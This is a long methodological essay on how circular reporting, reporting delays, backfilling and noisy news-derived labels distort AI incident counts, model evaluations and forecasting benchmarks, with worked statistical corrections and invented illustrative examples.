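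Language models that read the news can treat copies of one report as independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only from the reports. Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted none of the claims when told about the shared source. That is an overcorrection, since three copies of a report are as much evidence as one.

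These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment shows that an automated resolver for forecasting questions needs testing on copied news, because an ordinary accuracy test may contain few cases where all the copies are wrong.

### How a blog post became a study

In circular reporting, a claim comes back to its source looking like outside confirmation. The Guardian's headline about a "study" of deepfake fraud was part of one such case.

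The circle began with news reports of scams that used fake videos of Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister, Elon Musk and others. AIID editors turned these reports into entries. On 2 February Atherton summed up the latest 108 entries in the "default business model" post. The post describes patterns in the batch but doesn't estimate how common such fraud is or compare it with fraud that uses no deepfakes. Atherton acknowledges in it that the post relies on "public narrations of high-visibility incidents".

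On 9 February, shortly after the Guardian's article, the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie published *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), which credits the finding to "a study by the AI Incident Database". The article came from another outlet, Business AM, and quotes an expert who had spoken to the Guardian. *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026), in the trade publication Fraud Intelligence, calls the same post the AIID's "latest report". In the next roundup, in May, Atherton mentioned that the Guardian had reported on the analysis.

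A reader who searched that month for the claim that deepfake fraud had become a default business model could have found four publications in agreement. All four relied for that claim on one editor's reading of 108 entries, which came mostly from the press. The expert, Fred Heiding of Harvard, added an independent opinion about how cheap and convincing the tools had become. The claim may well be true, but the later articles add almost no evidence for it.

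Companies also reuse the database. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined the AIID's deepfake incidents with a list from another company, Resemble.AI, and presented the result as a study. A journalist who cites both Surfshark and the AIID is citing some of the same incidents twice.

Summaries like these can also be recorded as new incidents. AIM has an entry for a report in which Onfido, an identity-checking company, described a 31-fold rise in deepfake fraud (OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation*, 2023). It also has two entries titled *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (OECD, 2026), one added in April and the other in July. Both describe AI fraud worldwide, and the July entry gives total losses for the US and the UK. One victim's loss could therefore have its own entry and also be included in the total in another. If AIM picked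 up an article about the AIID's "study", it would record a summary of old incidents as a new incident.

### Detecting copies through shared mistakes

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate which of several conflicting sources is right without an answer key. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe one that accounts for copying between sources, based on work they first published in 2009. It jointly estimates how accurate each source is, which sources copy, and which answers are true.

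Shared mistakes are the main clue that one source copied another. Suppose two newspapers each get 80% of details right, and every detail, such as a robot's model, has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the newspapers work independently, the chance that both print the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%. If the second copies 80% of its details from the first, the chance is about 16%. Copying makes a shared mistake about 40 times as likely, but it makes a shared correct answer only 1.2 times as likely, because accurate newspapers often agree anyway.

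The algorithm then reduces the copier's vote. If it puts the probability of copying at 98%, and copiers copy 80% of their details, the second paper counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.98, or about 0.2 of a source. The algorithm also gives more weight to accurate sources.

But the algorithm can't find shared mistakes without first identifying the wrong answers, and it can't identify those without first working out which sources copied. It therefore starts by treating all sources as equally accurate and makes a first estimate of the copying. From this it calculates how likely each answer is to be true, and then how accurate each source is. It repeats these steps until the accuracies stop changing or it detects that the answers are switching back and forth.

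Dong and colleagues tested this on 877 online bookstores that listed author names for 1,263 books, often inconsistently. They checked the results for 100 random books against the covers. The most common answer was right for 71% of them. Allowing for each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing instead for copying between stores raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Also recognising similar answers raised it to 89%.

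This is good evidence that the method works for bookstores, but news is harder in several ways:

- Many labels are yes-or-no. If "no robot was involved" is the only possible wrong answer, a shared mistake is about four times as likely under copying, instead of 40 times.
- Copying from a good source leaves few shared mistakes, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. Papers that reprint a reliable news agency may therefore keep their full votes on the day the agency is wrong.
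- Two outlets that both copy a third can look as if they copied each other. The basic version of the algorithm considers only direct copying.
- The algorithm needs sources that cover many of the same things. Dong and colleagues looked at pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common, which were fewer than 1% of all pairs. Two local newspapers may never report the same AI incident.

If every outlet repeats the same false police statement, the algorithm has no competing answer to consider and accepts the statement as true.

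### Did the outlets check the story?

A defender of consensus could reply that outlets repeat a story because they checked it. An editor who reprints an article takes some responsibility for it and might have rejected a doubtful one. Agency stories may also be more reliable than a small paper's own reporting.

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes a historical American system in which wire staff verified and edited stories from member newspapers before distributing them. Local papers could then shorten the text to fit. The wire staff's checking is a reason to trust the agency, whether one paper reprinted its story or 50 did, but the papers that reprinted it did not necessarily add checks of their own.

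A widely copied source can still be unreliable. When Dong and colleagues took the most common answer among the ten most-copied bookstores, they were right for 58% of the books, compared with 71% when they used all the stores. News agencies have professional standards that bookstores lack, so the result may not apply to them. But the rogue drone story spread widely even though the Air Force had run no such test.

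New information in an article is some evidence that the reporter checked the story. A reporter who visits the scene of the robot collision will probably name another witness or give another figure. Metales and colleagues measured new information as the share of names, numbers and quotations in the later article that are missing from the earlier one. When they treated later articles with a share below 40% as copies, they caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports.

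The same test caught only 17% of 63 pairs in which both articles came from a common source, such as an agency story or a press release. Journalists who rewrite a press release often add names and figures without checking its main claim. An AI can also invent such details. When phi4 was told to add plausible details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites. An article that adds nothing new is therefore probably a copy, but new details don't show that anyone checked the central fact.

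Better evidence would come from the reporting process. A reporter might state in the article that they saw the robot's sensor log or interviewed the woman. Publication times also help, since a paper that posts an agency story two minutes after receiving it has had little time to check it. Known errors are useful too. Any outlet that repeated the invented quotations from the retracted Ars Technica article evidently had not checked them with Scott Shambaugh.

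The most direct test of whether a reprint is evidence that a story is true would compare how often outlets reprint true and false stories. Suppose 80% of an agency's stories are true, so the odds that a given story is true are 4 to 1. If a paper reprints 30% of the true stories and 30% of the false ones, a reprint doesn't change those odds. If it reprints 30% of the true stories but only 10% of the false ones, a reprint raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. A reprint in a second paper with the same record would raise them to 36 to 1, but only if that paper's editors made their own checks. If both papers drop false stories only when the agency withdraws them, the second reprint leaves the odds at 12 to 1.

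## Delays and revisions in the record

A reporter who checks a story publishes it later than one who copies it, and the database entry comes later still. Suppose a robot broke a woman's wrist on 3 March, the local paper reported it on 5 March, and an editor added it to the database on 20 April. The reporting delay is the time between an event and its appearance in the source being used. Here it was two days for the paper's readers and 48 days for the database's users. The database entry called the injury a sprain until the editor corrected it on 10 June.

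Researchers can sort incidents by any of these four dates, and each can produce a different trend. Suppose robots injure ten people in every quarter of a year. The press reports half of the injuries in the same quarter and half in the next. The database's editors add nothing in the second quarter but catch up by the end of the year, when they also correct ten older entries. On 31 December the database has 35 of the 40 injuries:

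| Sorted by date of | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| First report | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Database entry | 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Last change to the entry | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 |

Although the robots were equally dangerous all year, injuries seem to halve between the third and fourth quarters when counted by event date and to double when counted by entry date. The date of the last change mostly reflects when the editors were busy updating records.

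The AIID also shows different trends by entry date and by event date. The number of incidents added in each three-month period rose from 108 to 109 to 148. Atherton (2026) cautions that the time between an event and its entry "can vary considerably". Of the 109 entries that Atherton lists for February to April 2026, only 45 are for events in those months (24 in February, 15 in March and 6 in April). A count by event date at the end of April would have shown incidents falling by three-quarters in two months. The other 64 entries are for earlier events: 17 from January 2026, 33 from 2025, 10 from 2024, and one each from 2023, 2022, 2021 and 2017.

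Even the event date can be wrong. One of these entries concerns fake images that circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign, but it gives the date as 16 February 2025.

### Why recent months look quiet

April's incidents had less than a month to reach the database, while February's had up to three. Any record sorted by event date will therefore show too few incidents in its latest months, even if the actual rate has not changed.

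Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) counted 54, 33, 14 and 22 AIID incidents in the four quarters of 2023, and suggested that companies were starting to prevent such incidents. Surfshark collected the data on 16 January 2024, when some of December's incidents were only weeks old.

The number of incidents recorded for a year can rise after it is first published, as older events are added to the record, a practice known as backfilling. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual review by the university's institute for human-centred AI, gave 123 incidents for 2023. *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies that the total for 2023 had grown to about 149.

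Even if all 26 added incidents came from the second half of 2023, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. Late entries known by then could therefore explain at most about half of the fall Surfshark saw. The rest might reflect better prevention, less press attention, or less work by the database's editors.

Backfilling also distorts growth rates. The 56.4% rise compares a total for 2023 taken more than a year after it ended with a total for 2024 taken soon after it ended. Using the first published total for each year, 123 and 233, the rise is 89%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 incidents for 2025 and still gives 233 for 2024. Editors had probably added more 2024 incidents by then, so Stanford seems to have kept the old figure, although a footnote says that the database keeps updating past years. If so, the 55% rise from 233 to 362 compares totals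 taken equally soon after each year ended. Growth appears steady in Stanford's published figures, at 56% and then 55%, but appears to have slowed from 89% to 55% when first totals are used.

### How long the delays are

Abraham and colleagues measured delays in the AIID by subtracting the incident date from the report date. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes after 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days. Of these incidents, 97.7% appeared within four months, while deepfakes from before 2019 often took years to appear.

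The 170-day average for self-driving cars is a mean, while the one-day average for deepfakes is a median. A few very late reports can raise a mean greatly without affecting the median, and the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays has a median of only about 17 days. Still, reports about self-driving cars were much slower on either measure. Part of the gap may come from how editors date deepfakes. If nobody knows when a fake video first appeared, an editor may use the date of the first article, which makes the delay zero.

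The true delays could be shorter or longer than these figures. Abraham and colleagues don't specify whether they used only the first report of each incident, as the AI Incident Database does in its own chart of reporting lag. If they included later articles about trials and inquiries, the 170-day figure overstates how long the first report took. But they also excluded delays of more than five years, which makes delays look shorter. Recent incidents have the same effect, because an incident from last month can't yet have a delay of a year.

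The measurement also seems to cover only the delay until the report, but users of the database have to wait for the entry. The fake video of Luka Modrić, for example, is dated 3 December 2023 but did not appear in the AIID until spring 2026.

### A correction for late reports

If researchers know what share of events normally appears within a given time, they can estimate how many are still to come. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. Abraham and colleagues give two parameters for the self-driving delays, 2.84 and 2.59, and their appendix explains that these describe a lognormal distribution. This means that the natural logarithm of the delay in days follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The share of events that appear within *t* days is

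$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - 2.84}{2.59}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 30 days, the value in brackets is (3.40 − 2.84)/2.59, or 0.22, and *F* is 0.59. If 12 reports have appeared after 30 days, the estimated number of events is 12/0.59, or about 20.

| Days since the events | Share reported | Events suggested by 12 reports |
|---|---|---|
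| 7 | 37% | 33 |
| 30 | 59% | 20 |
| 90 | 74% | 16 |
| 180 | 82% | 15 |
| 365 | 88% | 14 |

These figures apply to events that all happened the stated number of days ago. In a calendar month that has just ended, events range from one to 30 days old. The formula then gives an average share of about 44%, so 12 reports would suggest about 27 events.

The estimate is uncertain because the counts are small. If each event has a 59% chance of appearing within 30 days, 12 reports could come from about 14 to 30 events. The curve is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the latest six months because 95% of the self-driving delays they observed were shorter than that, but under their curve the share is 82%. For deepfakes, they allowed the latest month's count to be multiplied by as much as five. A fivefold increase would mean that 80% of incidents were still unreported, which is hard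 to reconcile with a median delay of one day.

### When the correction works

The correction depends mainly on reporting delays staying the same. If reporters became faster, so that 90% of events appeared within 30 days, twelve reports would mean about 13 events. The old curve would still give 20, making faster journalism look like a 50% rise in harm. Delays for deepfakes have shrunk from years to days. Abraham and colleagues therefore used only post-2021 delays in their correction, and they leave delays that change over time to future work.

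The correction also covers only events that someone eventually reports. If the press never reports 60% of robot injuries, the estimate of 20 events means that 50 injuries occurred, and waiting longer won't reveal the other 30. A month with no reports stays at zero however large the correction is. This matters for self-driving cars because more than half of the months in the AIID series have no incidents.

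Mengesha and colleagues argue that a constant bias cancels out, but this applies to delays only if incidents from both periods have had the same time to enter the databases. They compared 2024 with 2025 using databases as of 2026, which gave incidents from 2024 an extra year to appear. They may therefore have underestimated the growth in database entries, although late additions could hardly explain a rise from 2 entries to 12.

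### Lawsuits that become new incidents

AIM adds articles to a record for only four days, while lawsuits and official inquiries usually take months. If the injured woman sues the robot's maker in September, the language model that checks for duplicates may not match the court filing to the collision. AIM would then record a second incident in September, and perhaps a third when the court rules the following year. An increase in lawsuits over old injuries could therefore appear in AIM as an increase in new injuries.

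The original record may also stay out of date. OECD generates the summary, severity and other details when it adds a record. If the woman's injury turned out to be permanent, the March record could still describe it as minor.

The AIID's editors can attach later reports to an existing entry, so a lawsuit does not have to result in a new one. But legal action can also bring an old case to their attention. In the 2017 case among the 109 entries, the UK High Court later found that a betting company had unlawfully profiled a problem gambler. The AI Incident Database (2024) listed a fatal Tesla crash from May 2022 and an Air Canada chatbot's false promise of a discount from November 2022 in a roundup for February 2024. Both would count towards 2024 if incidents were counted by entry date.

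### First-report bias

An early article can't describe what happened afterwards. First-report bias is the error that results when researchers treat it as the whole story.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. They used 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. For each entry they used one article, which was the first report in the AIID and the first linked article in the other two. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that each article described someone taking after the incident. It found none in 2,803 entries (29%), which were labeled "No mitigation taken".

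Using one article per entry stops heavily covered incidents from dominating the results. But an article published on 5 March about a robot could mention the maker's apology but not a recall two weeks later or a settlement the next year. Coding from a single article will tend to miss recalls, fines, compensation, court rulings and inquiry findings, and would also miss a retraction of the article itself. Apologies and denials come quickly, so they will look more common relative to slower responses than they are.

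The checks that Popchanovska and colleagues ran could not detect this bias. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare the results for 100 random entries with the articles. It found that 86.7% of the 375 extracted statements were faithful and that all 26 labels of "No mitigation taken" were correct. A label counted as correct if the article mentioned no response, even if the company later recalled its product.

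Popchanovska and colleagues say that they studied publicly reported responses rather than everything organisations did, but readers could easily mistake their 29% for the share of incidents that nobody acted on. Coding both the first and latest articles for a random sample of AIID entries with several reports would show how much the choice of article matters.

### Labels with an "as known on" date

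Waiting for more reports makes labels more accurate but delays their use. On the fitted curve, the share of self-driving incidents that have been reported rises from 59% after one month to 82% after six, but only to 88% after twelve. A researcher comparing two past years can wait for the later reports, while a regulator who suspects faulty brakes has to decide before they arrive.

Causes can take longer to establish than counts. After the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, investigators took six months to announce that someone had been in the driver's seat, and they did not give the cause until 2023.

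With versioned labels, researchers don't have to choose a single moment at which to fix the record. Each version has an "as known on" date, and a correction adds a new version without deleting the old one. A researcher can repeat an earlier study with its original labels, or count each year's incidents as they were known six months after the year ended. An evaluator can judge a decision both by what people knew at the time and by what later turned out to be true. Versioning would also help with fact-checks that their publishers withdraw and with forecasting tests that rely on wrong publication dates.

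The data file for the AIID counts in Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) has a version date, 20 April 2026, and a warning that figures for past years may change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also cites a dated archive copy of the chart, which lets readers recover the older figures. The 2026 data file also gives the dates when Stanford published its report and Our World in Data accessed it, but not when anyone counted the AIID's entries. Surfshark did give the date of its count, so readers can see that its fourth quarter had ended only 16 days earlier.

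## How wrong labels change a score

Even the latest version of a label can be wrong. Suppose an AI system must answer, for each of 1,000 districts, whether delivery robots injured anyone there last month. The answer key comes from news reports and is wrong for a share *e* of the districts. The system answers correctly for a share *a*.

If the system's mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, it can earn a point in two ways. It can be right where the label is right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It can also be wrong where the label is wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. That has probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Measured accuracy is the sum:

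$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, close to the 4.9% that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automated resolver. A system that is right 95% of the time then scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. One that is right 99% of the time scores 94.1%, and a perfect one scores only 95%.

The better system still comes first, because every gap in accuracy is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*. Here a gap of 4 points becomes 3.6. The distortion is larger when comparing the number of mistakes. The better system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the other makes 50, but the wrong labels change these counts to 59 and 95, so a fivefold difference appears to be less than twofold.

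An evaluator who knows *e* can reverse the calculation. For the better system, (0.941 − 0.05)/0.9 gives back the true 99%.

### Mistakes shared with the press

A language model that searches the news will often repeat the errors of an answer key that comes from the same news. Let *s* be the share of wrong labels for which the system gives the same wrong answer. Both are then wrong on a share *es* of all questions, and both are right on a share *a* − *e* + *es*. Adding these gives

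$$m = a - e + 2es$$

With 5% of the labels wrong, four systems would score as follows:

| System | True accuracy | Wrong labels it repeats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the press | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeats half of the press's errors | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 97% | 3% | 92.3% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The system that always repeats the press scores higher than one that is right more often, even one that is always right. Partial copying can be enough. A system that is right 95% of the time and repeats more than 23% of the wrong labels scores higher than the one that is right 97% of the time.

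Wrong labels can also spread between tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in older tests, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, reappear unchanged in newer ones. A system that makes the same errors would score higher on several tests at once, and those scores could look like independent evidence of its ability.

### Forecasts

When accuracy is the measure, random label errors leave the better system ahead on average. With the Brier score they can reverse the order.

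Let *d* be the distance between a forecast and the outcome, which the Brier score squares. A flipped label changes the score from *d*² to (1 − *d*)², which adds 1 − 2*d*. For a forecast of 90% for an injury that happened, the score goes from 0.01 to 0.81. If a share *e* of labels flip at random, the average score therefore rises by

$$e(1-2d)$$

where *d* is now the average distance between forecast and truth. Lower scores are better, so forecasters who are usually close to the truth lose the most. With 5% of labels wrong, a forecaster with an average distance of 0.05 loses 0.045, as much as the whole gap between the best and worst of the three models that Bosse and colleagues scored. Someone who says 50% to everything loses nothing.

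Compare a bold forecaster with a cautious one:

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts given | 95% or 5% | 75% or 25% |
| Questions on the right side of 50% | 90% | 93% |
| Average distance from the truth | 0.14 | 0.285 |
| Brier score with correct labels | 0.0925 | 0.0975 |
| Brier score with 5% of labels wrong | 0.1285 | 0.1190 |

The bold forecaster is slightly better but appears clearly worse.

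Faulty labels also change which forecast is best. Suppose the label will be "yes" with probability *q*, and a forecaster says *f*. The expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$$

The slope of the score with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *q*), so the score is lowest when *f* equals *q*. The forecast that scores best is therefore the probability of the label, which may be far from the probability of the event.

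For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that a robot will injure someone in a suburb next month. The press reports 40% of such injuries and never invents one, so the chance of a "yes" label is 36%. A forecaster who says 90% can expect a Brier score of 0.52, and one who says 36% can expect a better score of 0.23. Training a model on these scores would teach it to predict press reports of injuries. The model would seem well calibrated, because 36% of its 36% forecasts would get a "yes" label, but it would understate the chance of injury by more than half.

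Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction for known error rates. If false "yes" and false "no" labels are equally likely, the corrected score is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,S(\text{label}) - e\,S(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

where *S* is the ordinary score. With 5% of labels wrong, a forecast of 90% gets −0.034 for a "yes" label and 0.854 for a "no". If the injury happened, the label is "yes" 95% of the time, and the average is 0.01, which is the score the forecast deserves. Individual scores become noisier, though, and the noise grows with the error rate. The correction also fails if the label errors depend on the forecast, as they would for a forecaster who reads the same mistaken articles as the resolver.

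### Correcting a count for missed and false reports

News labels usually miss more events than they invent, so one error rate is not enough for a count. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, uses sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) instead. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results. If the true share of events is ρ, the observed share is

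$$\rho^* = \text{Se}\,\rho + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\rho)$$

The first term is the events that the test catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for ρ gives

$$\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

In the city with camera footage of 1,000 close encounters, the press reported 39 injuries, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98%. The correction gives an injury rate of (0.039 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.05, or 50 injuries, which is the true number.

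The raw count was too low here, but it can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel only when the true share is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 3.2% in this city. If only 10 of the 1,000 encounters had caused an injury, the press would have reported about 24 injuries, 20 of them false. Mengesha and colleagues' argument that a database gives a lower bound therefore holds only if there are fewer false entries than missed events.

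Without the footage, a researcher would have to guess the sensitivity and specificity. The estimate depends heavily on the guess:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 50 |
| 60% | 98% | 33 |
| 20% | 98% | 106 |
| 40% | 99% | 74 |
| 40% | 97% | 24 |
| 40% | 96% | −3 |

Changing the specificity by one percentage point changes the estimate by about half, because one point equals nearly 10 false reports and the press made only 39 reports in all. The negative estimate is clearly the result of a bad guess, but the estimates in the other rows all look plausible.

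Measuring the error rates helps only if the sample is large enough. In a survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from zero to nearly 10%. The specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two of them had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been negative, and if none had, it would have been 5.7%.

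A larger sample may still be too small if the condition is rare. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) re-examines a study in Santa Clara, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive for antibodies. The test had also been positive for 2 of 401 people known to be uninfected. That result is compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%, which would produce about 50 positives in the study even if nobody were infected. Toulis concludes that the true share could have been anywhere from 0% to 2%.

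Correcting a rate for wrong labels can produce an impossible negative number. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue came from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, but readers could take the zero as evidence that nothing happened.

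No correction can recover events from a source that contains none of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. If the check has a sensitivity of zero and never gives a false alarm, the correction formula becomes 0/0. The same problem arises for a type of harm with no entries in an incident database, such as gradual desensitization in children.

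Correcting two systems' scores with the same error rates can also reverse their ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a language model grade biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but after a correction that used one set of error rates for both, it appeared to be 33 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The grader was far worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so error rates measured on one model's answers did not apply to the other's.

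Someone who counts incidents could easily make this mistake. In the invented example of the six filters, the database recorded 86% of fatal robotaxi crashes but only 1.4% of biased credit models, or 14 out of 1,000. A researcher who measured sensitivity on the crashes and applied it to the credit models would estimate that only 16 biased credit models existed.

The specificity of an incident database is usually unknown, but a researcher can estimate the true count without it by checking a random sample of entries to find what share are real. The estimate is the number of entries times that share, divided by the sensitivity. For the city, 39 × (20/39)/0.4 again gives 50. Finding the sensitivity still requires a source that records the injuries the press missed.

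### What happened when researchers re-examined labels

Real label errors are not always random, as two experiments with language models show.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examines labels for hallucinations, which are statements in a machine-written summary that the original news article doesn't support. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for hallucinations in two existing datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. The two models' answers and the original label did not all match in 41 QAGS-C cases and 242 SummEval cases. Two of the researchers chose new labels for all 41 and for 100 of the 242, then extrapolated to the rest.

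| | QAGS-C, old labels | QAGS-C, new labels | SummEval, old labels | SummEval, new labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

With the new labels, Gemini's lead on QAGS-C grew from 1.7 points to 6.0, while GPT's lead on SummEval almost disappeared. The published percentages imply that 22 of the 235 labels in QAGS-C changed. If 22 random labels had been wrong, a true lead of 6.0 points would have shrunk only to about 4.8, so the old labels had evidently lowered Gemini's score more than GPT's.

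The new labels may inflate both models' scores. The researchers saw each model's reasoning before choosing labels. When they disagreed, they settled the label by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models under test. They also kept every original label that both models had accepted, so any mistake shared by the label and both models remained.

In the other experiment, the ranking did change. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 tests of fact verifiers, which are systems that decide whether a document supports a statement. They used language models to find 344 examples in which a model had rejected the label for seemingly good reasons. After reading these, they judged 117 labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous.

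Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the scores of all nine systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, but MiniCheck, a small specialised verifier, fell from second place to fifth as three larger models overtook it.

This shows that label problems can change a ranking, but the new ranking isn't necessarily correct. Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where one of four large language models disagreed with the label. They left those four out of the comparison, but other large models may share their mistakes, and the scores on the ambiguous examples suggest that they do. Against the original labels, OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on those examples and MiniCheck scored 30.9, while guessing would have scored about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the 14 tests label ambiguous cases differently, but inconsistent labels alone would pull scores towards 50.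 A score of 9.4 means that o1 chose the opposite of the label almost every time, which is likely if the examples were selected because similar models disagreed with their labels.

Checking a random sample of all labels, without seeing any system's answers, would avoid this problem and give a usable error rate. The 117 wrong labels don't give an error rate for the 14 tests, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered and rebalanced the examples.

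Scores can also change when researchers define an outcome differently. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models ranked in the same order under every definition of the outcome. Under one definition, however, Claude's unadjusted forecasts beat a forecast that gave every trial the same probability, while under another no model's unadjusted forecasts did.

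### Labels that hide disagreement

Many labels combine several people's judgements, which can make an AI system look better than a person. Suppose five editors choose between two labels for each article by majority vote, and each editor is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. An AI system that is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, will match the majority on 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058, or about 77% of articles. Any two editors will agree on only 68%, so the system seems to outperform the editors even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

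*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in tests of AI systems that grade software. Nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and the label for each piece was their median rating. The model Mistral Large's agreement with the median was 0.28 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance, while the students' agreement with one another was only 0.23. The paper then compared each student with the median of the other eight. The students' agreement rose to 0.40, higher than the model's, although with so few pieces of code the difference could be due to chance.

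Testing a model only on the items that human raters disputed most can also make it seem better than the raters, because items chosen for their disagreement are naturally ones on which they agree poorly. On summaries of code that three people had all rated differently for content, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters by 0.43. Then He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to choose the disputed summaries. This person seemed to beat the others by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python.

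He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement. AIM could support this for news by publishing the votes behind each record. Currently, a cluster in which three of five articles describe an incident gets the same label as one in which all five do.

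## Forecasting questions written and settled from news

Researchers write many of the questions in forecasting tests from news articles, and later they or their software read other articles to decide the answers. Mistakes in deciding the answers put wrong labels in the answer key. Badly written questions are harder to spot, because the wording can reveal the answer even when every label is correct.

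### Questions written after the event

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, describe Daily Oracle, a benchmark that turns each day's news into questions about events that the tested model is supposed to predict. Its software picks six articles a day from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR, three at random and three on hot topics. Language models then work through four steps:

1. A model summarises the article and drops it if it reports nothing new. The publication date becomes the date on which the question resolves.
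2. A stronger model writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions, with answers. Its instructions are to make the first yes-or-no answer "Yes" and the second "No".
3. The same model adds three wrong options to each multiple-choice question.
4. A model gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether anyone could have known it before publication. Questions with fewer than 13 of the 14 points are left out.

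By the end of 2024, this process had produced 31,510 questions. The local paper's article about the robot collision might have become the question "Will a delivery robot break a pedestrian's wrist in the city by 5 March?", with the answer "Yes".

Dai and colleagues had four people check 60 of the questions. The model's decisions to keep or drop a question matched the people's combined scores 85% of the time, but the people agreed only weakly with each other (kappa of 0.26). The filter also misses some flaws. One published question asks how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, "as reported by February 2024". Astronomers can calculate that years ahead, so the question tests knowledge instead of foresight.

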